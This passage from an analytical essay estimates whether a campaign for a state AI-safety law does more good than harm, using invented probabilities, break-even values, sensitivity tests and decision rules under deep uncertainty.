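Until such data exist, an analyst has to estimate *w* and *a* by judgement, and it helps to do this one law at a time. The analyst lists the later laws at stake, gives each a value and estimates its chance of passing in three situations: there is no campaign and the first rule fails, there is a campaign and the rule fails, and there is a campaign and the rule passes. The numbers in the table are invented, and the later laws have the same total value of 300 as in the earlier example.

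| Later law | Value | No campaign | Campaign, rule fails | Campaign, rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar law in another state | 50 | 40% | 39% | 45% |
| Stricter law in the same state | 50 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Federal law | 200 | 30% | 29.5% | 25.5% |

The cost of the attempt is calculated from the difference between the first two columns of percentages. The percentage for the similar state law falls by one point, a loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the percentage for the federal law falls by half a point, a loss of 0.005 × 200 = 1. The total loss is 1.5, so *a* is 1.5 ÷ 300 = 0.005.

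Comparing the last two columns gives the net loss from a win. The other state gains a law to copy, which adds 0.06 × 50 = 3. The stricter law loses 0.08 × 50 = 4 and the federal law loses 0.04 × 200 = 8. The net loss is 9, so *w* is 9 ÷ 300 = 0.03. In the earlier example, the campaign raised the first rule's chance of passing by five percentage points, and the rule was worth 70 after opposition. Subtracting the loss of 9 from the rule's value makes the campaign worth 0.05 × (70 − 9) − 1.5 = 1.55.

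The net loss of 9 combines harm from opponents with help from the precedent. To separate them, the analyst can estimate the last column again, assuming that opponents don't react to the win. Suppose the chances would then be 47%, 22% and 31%. Without a reaction, the win would add 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 to the expected value of later laws, compared with a failed campaign. The opponents' reaction takes away 1 + 5 + 11 = 17, leaving the net loss of 9.

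The estimates for a failed campaign need the most care, because the loss it causes counts in full. In this case, changing the half-point loss on the federal law to a half-point gain would raise the campaign's value from 1.55 to 3.55, while changing the four-point loss that follows a win to a four-point gain would raise it only to 2.35.

Backlash can lower a law's chance of passing by no more than the chance it started with. About 12% of the state AI bills introduced in 2025 became law that year, so scaring off every sponsor of an average bill would lower its chance by at most 12 percentage points. If supporters would reintroduce a bill every year, its starting chance should cover that whole period, which makes the limit higher.

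The analyst also has to adjust the values if one law would displace another. If the federal law would override the similar law in another state, that state law is worth 50 only if the federal law fails. If the federal law has a 30% chance of passing, the state law's expected value falls to 35.

Several people who know the legislatures well should fill in the table separately and before the vote. After a defeat like the one in Utah, people can easily remember a bill's chances as better than they were.

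## How far the result depends on the assumptions

Most of the numbers in the worked example are invented, and its final value of 1.25 is a gain of 2.75 minus a loss of 1.5. A modest error in some inputs would mean the campaign is harmful overall, while other inputs could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells British officials to do a similar check before they spend public money. They must calculate "switching values" (break-even values) for their preferred option, which show how far a key variable would have to change before the option stopped being worthwhile.

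### Break-even values

With the baseline inputs, the formula gives

N = 0.05 × [100 × (0.80 − 0.10) − 0.05 × 300] − 0.005 × 300 = 1.25.

The break-even value of *a*, the effect of the attempt on later laws, is about 0.9 percentage points. This is the value at which N is zero if the other inputs stay the same. The loss from the attempt is then 2.75, and 2.75 ÷ 300 is about 0.009.

If only *b* or *w* changes, N reaches zero when the total inside the brackets falls from 55 to 30, because 0.05 × 30 equals the attempt's cost of 1.5. This happens when *b* is 0.35, since 100 × (0.80 − 0.35) − 15 = 30, or when *w* is about 0.133, since 70 − 0.133 × 300 ≈ 30. W appears twice in the formula, and adding its two effects gives N = 3.5 − 0.0075 × W, which reaches zero when W is about 467. If only Δp changes, N reaches zero when Δp is 1.5 ÷ 55, or about 2.7 percentage points.

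The last column of the table also subtracts a campaign cost of 0.5, which matches the earlier case of a $5 million campaign for a rule worth $1 billion.

| Input | Baseline | Break-even | Break-even with the campaign's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, fall in later laws' chances from the attempt | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.75 points |
| *w*, fall in later laws' chances from a win | 5 points | 13 points | 10 points |
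| *b*, share of the rule's value lost to induced opposition | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| W, value of the later laws | 300 | 467 | 400 |
| Δp, rise in the rule's chance of adoption | 5 points | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |

The estimate is most sensitive to *a*. An error of half a point in *a* changes N by 1.5, as much as an error of 0.30 in *b*. Because a reversal in the example destroys half of the rule's value, an error of 0.30 in *b* means misjudging the chance of reversal by 60 percentage points.

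In this example, *b* can't reach its break-even value. The chance of reversal starts at 40%, so opponents can raise it by at most 60 points, which would make *b* 0.30. Even if repeal halfway through the rule's life were certain, N would still be positive, at 0.05 × (50 − 15) − 1.5 = 0.25. Repeal alone could make the campaign harmful only if it came before the halfway point.

The sign of N depends on Δp only when *a* is not zero. If *a* is zero, N is 55 × Δp, so even a campaign with very little chance of success does some good on average. If *a* is half a point, a campaign with a Δp below 2.7 points does harm on average. Campaigners probably overestimate Δp, as people usually are too hopeful about their own projects. HM Treasury tells officials to correct for optimism using their organisation's past forecasting errors. If an advocacy group's campaigns typically achieve half of what it predicts,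 Δp in the example falls to 2.5 points and N is about −0.1.

Doubling both V and W doubles N but doesn't change its sign. Two donors who agree that the later laws are worth about three times as much as the first can therefore agree on whether the campaign does more good than harm, even if their estimates of the value of preventing an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand. The size of V matters once they compare N with the campaign's cost.

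### Changing several inputs at once

Each break-even value is correct only if all the other inputs are right. If Δp were 10 points instead of 5, for example, the break-even value of *a* would be 1.8 points instead of 0.9. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) describes this kind of one-at-a-time test as a local measure around a nominal point.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to show how much a test misses when it changes only one input at a time. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube, where each side is the range of one input and the baseline is at the centre. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all the inputs are extreme together. All the points it can reach lie inside a sphere that touches the faces, which fills about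 half of the cube. The equivalent share falls to about 4% with the seven inputs in this formula, and to 0.25% with ten.

High values of *b*, *w* and *a* need to be tested together because a hostile political climate would raise all three. The same donors could pay for a repeal campaign and frighten the sponsors of the next bill. N stays positive if only one value rises: it is 0.75 if *b* rises to 0.20, 0.875 if *w* rises to 7.5 points, and 0.5 if *a* rises to 0.75 points. If all three rise, N is 0.05 × (60 − 22.5) − 2.25, or about −0.4.

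The next table compares the baseline with a mild and a severe case. Δp, V, *s* and W stay at their baseline values throughout.

| Case | *b* | *w* | *a* | Calculation | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.02 | 0 | −0.2 points | 0.05 × (78 − 0) + 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Baseline | 0.10 | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 × (70 − 15) − 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Severe | 0.30 | 10 points | 1 point | 0.05 × (50 − 30) − 3 | −2 |

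In the mild case, opponents barely affect the rule, and the attempt slightly helps later laws, perhaps by attracting new donors to the cause. In the severe case, opponents are certain to get the rule reversed halfway through its life, and the attempt hurts later laws whether or not the campaign wins.

Going from the baseline to the severe case lowers N by 3.25, of which *a* accounts for 1.5, *b* for 1.0 and *w* for 0.75. If *a* were zero, N would be positive (0.05 × 20 = 1) even with the severe values of *b* and *w*. If *b* were at its mild value but *a* and *w* were at their severe values, N would still be negative (−0.6).

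Real plans can also depend on a combination of conditions. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the research organisation RAND tested a Southern California water agency's plan under 200 sets of assumptions. The plan became too expensive in about 120 of them. The main cause was less rain combined with less water seeping into the ground and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. If only one or two of these happened, the plan should have performed reasonably well.

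### Which inputs have data behind them

The best evidence is on the rule's survival. A repeal risk of 1–5% a year, the range suggested earlier for state frontier laws, puts *s* between about 0.80 and 0.95. The research on energy lobbying suggests *b* is about 0.015, close to the mild case.

That figure comes from applying results from energy bills to an AI law, and in one case to spending far outside the range of the data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists "wishful extrapolation" among the practices that make policy analysis look more certain than it is, and this may be an example. But the conclusion would hold even with a large error. If *b* were ten times higher, at 0.15, N would still be 1.0.

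More precise spending data would help even less. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by the industry's super PACs in the 2026 midterms at $27.9 million, while Citation Needed counted $37.6 million for Leading the Future's network alone. If all of the $9.7 million difference were induced opposition, it would add about a third of a percentage point to the reversal risk, using the higher of the two rates derived from the Waxman-Markey study. Through *b*, that would change N by less than 0.01.

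The available evidence on *w* mostly concerns how large it could be. Only about 12% of state AI bills pass, so an average bill's chance of passing can fall by at most 12 percentage points, just below the break-even value of 13. A federal bill with a better chance of passing could lose more. The White House stopped Utah's bill, which shows that a large loss is possible, but not how much of that loss an earlier safety win caused.

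There is almost no evidence about *a*, and even its sign is a guess. More data on bills are unlikely to change that. A researcher would need roughly 65,000 bills in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 12% to 11.5% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Each group would be more than fifty times the number of bills that state legislators introduced in 2025.

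Leaving out a factor because it is hard to measure can decide the answer. In 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They had no way to predict whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack, so they assumed it would pay nothing. RAND's analysts tried every level of compensation from 0% to 100%, along with thousands of combinations of other assumptions. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved money over a very wide range of these assumptions, and that assuming almost any level of compensation other than zero would have changed the agencies' answer.

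It is better to divide *a* into parts that people can argue about. For example, if a campaign has a 5% chance of prompting opponents to found or greatly enlarge a lasting organisation, and that organisation would lower later laws' chances of passing by 10 percentage points, then *a* is 0.05 × 10, or half a point. If the chance is 10%, *a* is one point, as in the severe case. If the campaign might also strengthen supporters, the expected benefit should be calculated in the same way and subtracted.

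The November elections are a reason to lower the 10 points. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Gage notes that all 11 candidates targeted by two super PACs critical of the industry lost. The Democratic landslide could explain much of this, so the adjustment should be small.

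Δp and the ratio of W to V are also judgements. The ratio may have changed since the elections. Hashim expects a federal law early in 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. A donor who agrees might raise W from 300 to 500, which would lower N to −0.25. But Hashim also thinks Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and so need only four Republican votes, and that AI companies will tone down their opposition. If so, a state campaign is less of a threat to the federal law, and *a* and *w* should be lower.

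### How long the rule matters

A rule can lose its value long before anyone repeals it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computation to train than the RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still be above the threshold.

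Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why the amount of computation has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers now improve models with methods such as distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and rules based on computation often don't account for these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024.

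A law with a fixed threshold could apply to more models each year and still miss some of the most capable ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

Suppose the rule in the example does all of its good in the first three years. A repeal in the fifth year then removes none of its value, so *s* is 1 and *b* is 0, and N rises to 0.05 × (100 − 15) − 1.5 = 2.75. An early interruption would be much worse for such a rule. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. If the override began as soon as the rule took effect, a rule that does the same amount of good each year for ten years would lose 30% of its value, while one that does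 all of its good in the first three years would lose everything.

A short horizon also makes damage to the next law more serious. If the danger is growing, a later and stronger law could be worth far more than the first. Doubling W to 600 lowers N from 2.75 to 0.5. Delay also takes away a larger share of the later law's value. If that law would be useful for only five years, a win that delays it by a year removes a fifth of its value. Raising *w* to 0.20 for this reason also lowers N from 2.75 to 0.5, and making both changes lowers it to −4.

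This balance also depends on the discount rate, which determines how much less future benefits count than present ones. The British Treasury's guidance now advises an extra test of this rate, according to *Forthcoming change* (2026), a notice about transport appraisal. Manski (2026) notes in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* that a low rate in climate economics favours fast and aggressive cuts in emissions. Here a low rate can favour holding back, because it gives more weight to the later laws that a campaign might endanger. If those laws come five years after the first one, discounting them at 10% a year reduces W from 300 to 186 and raises N from 1.25 to 2.1.

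### Deciding when the sign is uncertain

If the mild and severe cases were the only possibilities, funding the campaign would be worthwhile on average as long as the probability of the severe case was no higher than 69%. Including the campaign's cost of 0.5 lowers that limit to 62%.

Some donors will have no credible way to choose such a probability. Lempert and colleagues call this deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. Manski describes two rules that researchers use in such cases. Under maximin, a donor chooses the option with the best worst outcome. The donor would not fund the campaign, because doing nothing yields 0 and the campaign could yield −2. Under minimax regret, a donor works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and chooses the option with the smallest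 maximum gap. Funding the campaign could turn out 2 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 4.5 worse than funding it, so the donor would fund the campaign.

Both rules require judgement, because someone has to decide which cases to consider. If *a* in the severe case were 2 points instead of 1, N would be −5 and minimax regret would also lead to rejecting the campaign.

Comparing two versions of a campaign is often easier than deciding whether either is good. Both versions seek the same law and put the same later laws at risk, so errors in V and W affect both. Suppose a quieter campaign uses private meetings with legislators from both parties instead of advertising. It raises the law's chance of adoption by 4 percentage points instead of 5, but its effect on later laws, good or bad, is 40% as large.

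| Option | Mild | Baseline | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaign | 4.5 | 1.25 | −2 |
| Quieter campaign | 3.4 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| No campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quieter campaign is worse in the mild case, where publicity helps, but it loses much less in the severe case. It is now the minimax-regret choice, because its result is never more than about 1.1 below that of the best option. The 40% is a guess, but people who have worked on both kinds of campaign can judge it better than they can judge *a* itself.

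A donor can also pay for a campaign in stages. RAND found that if the water agency kept the same early investments but reviewed them every five years, the number of failures fell from about 120 to 30. An advocacy group might draft a bill and talk to possible sponsors first, then decide on advertising after seeing how companies and the White House respond. Staging works less well for a law than for a water plan because introducing the bill may provoke opponents, so the most useful time to stop and reconsider is before anyone introduces it.

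Research can help if it might change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to calculate what learning an input's true value is worth. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 point, so that N is either 2.75 or −0.25 points. A donor who doesn't know the value of *a* would fund the campaign, because N averages 1.25 points. Knowing *a* would let the donor avoid a loss of 0.25 points half the time, so the knowledge is worth 0.125 points, or $1.25 million if the rule is worth $1 billion.

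By contrast, if *w* is equally likely to be 0 or 10 points, N is either 2.0 or 0.5. The donor would fund the campaign either way, so learning *w* alone has no value. The same is true of *b* if it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.20. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* likewise describes the value of research on an input as depending partly on how uncertain the decision is.

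Jackson and colleagues vary closely related inputs together, since evidence about one is usually evidence about the others. If the mild and severe cases are equally likely, finding out which is true raises the expected value from 1.25 to 2.25, a gain of 1.0, or $10 million. No study could provide perfect knowledge, so these figures are upper limits on the value of research. They still suggest that a donor should spend more on learning how hostile the political climate is than on refining repeal rates. Confidential interviews with likely sponsors would be a cheap start. The new Congress's first few months will also be informative, though waiting is a drawback if the rule is urgent.

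An estimate this uncertain is more useful as a condition than as a single number such as 1.25, which suggests more precision than the inputs have. If the other inputs are roughly right, the campaign does more good than harm as long as the attempt lowers later laws' chances by less than about one percentage point. HM Treasury warns that estimating probabilities for different scenarios can itself introduce "spurious accuracy", so adding decimal places or running thousands of simulations won't improve a guess about *a*.

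People may also choose a range for *a* that gives the result they want. Saltelli and colleagues warn that analysts may adjust their ranges when an honest one would show that a project could bring large losses as well as large gains. An advocacy group seeking money has a reason to choose a narrow range for *a*, so a donor could ask someone sceptical of the campaign to propose another before anyone calculates N.
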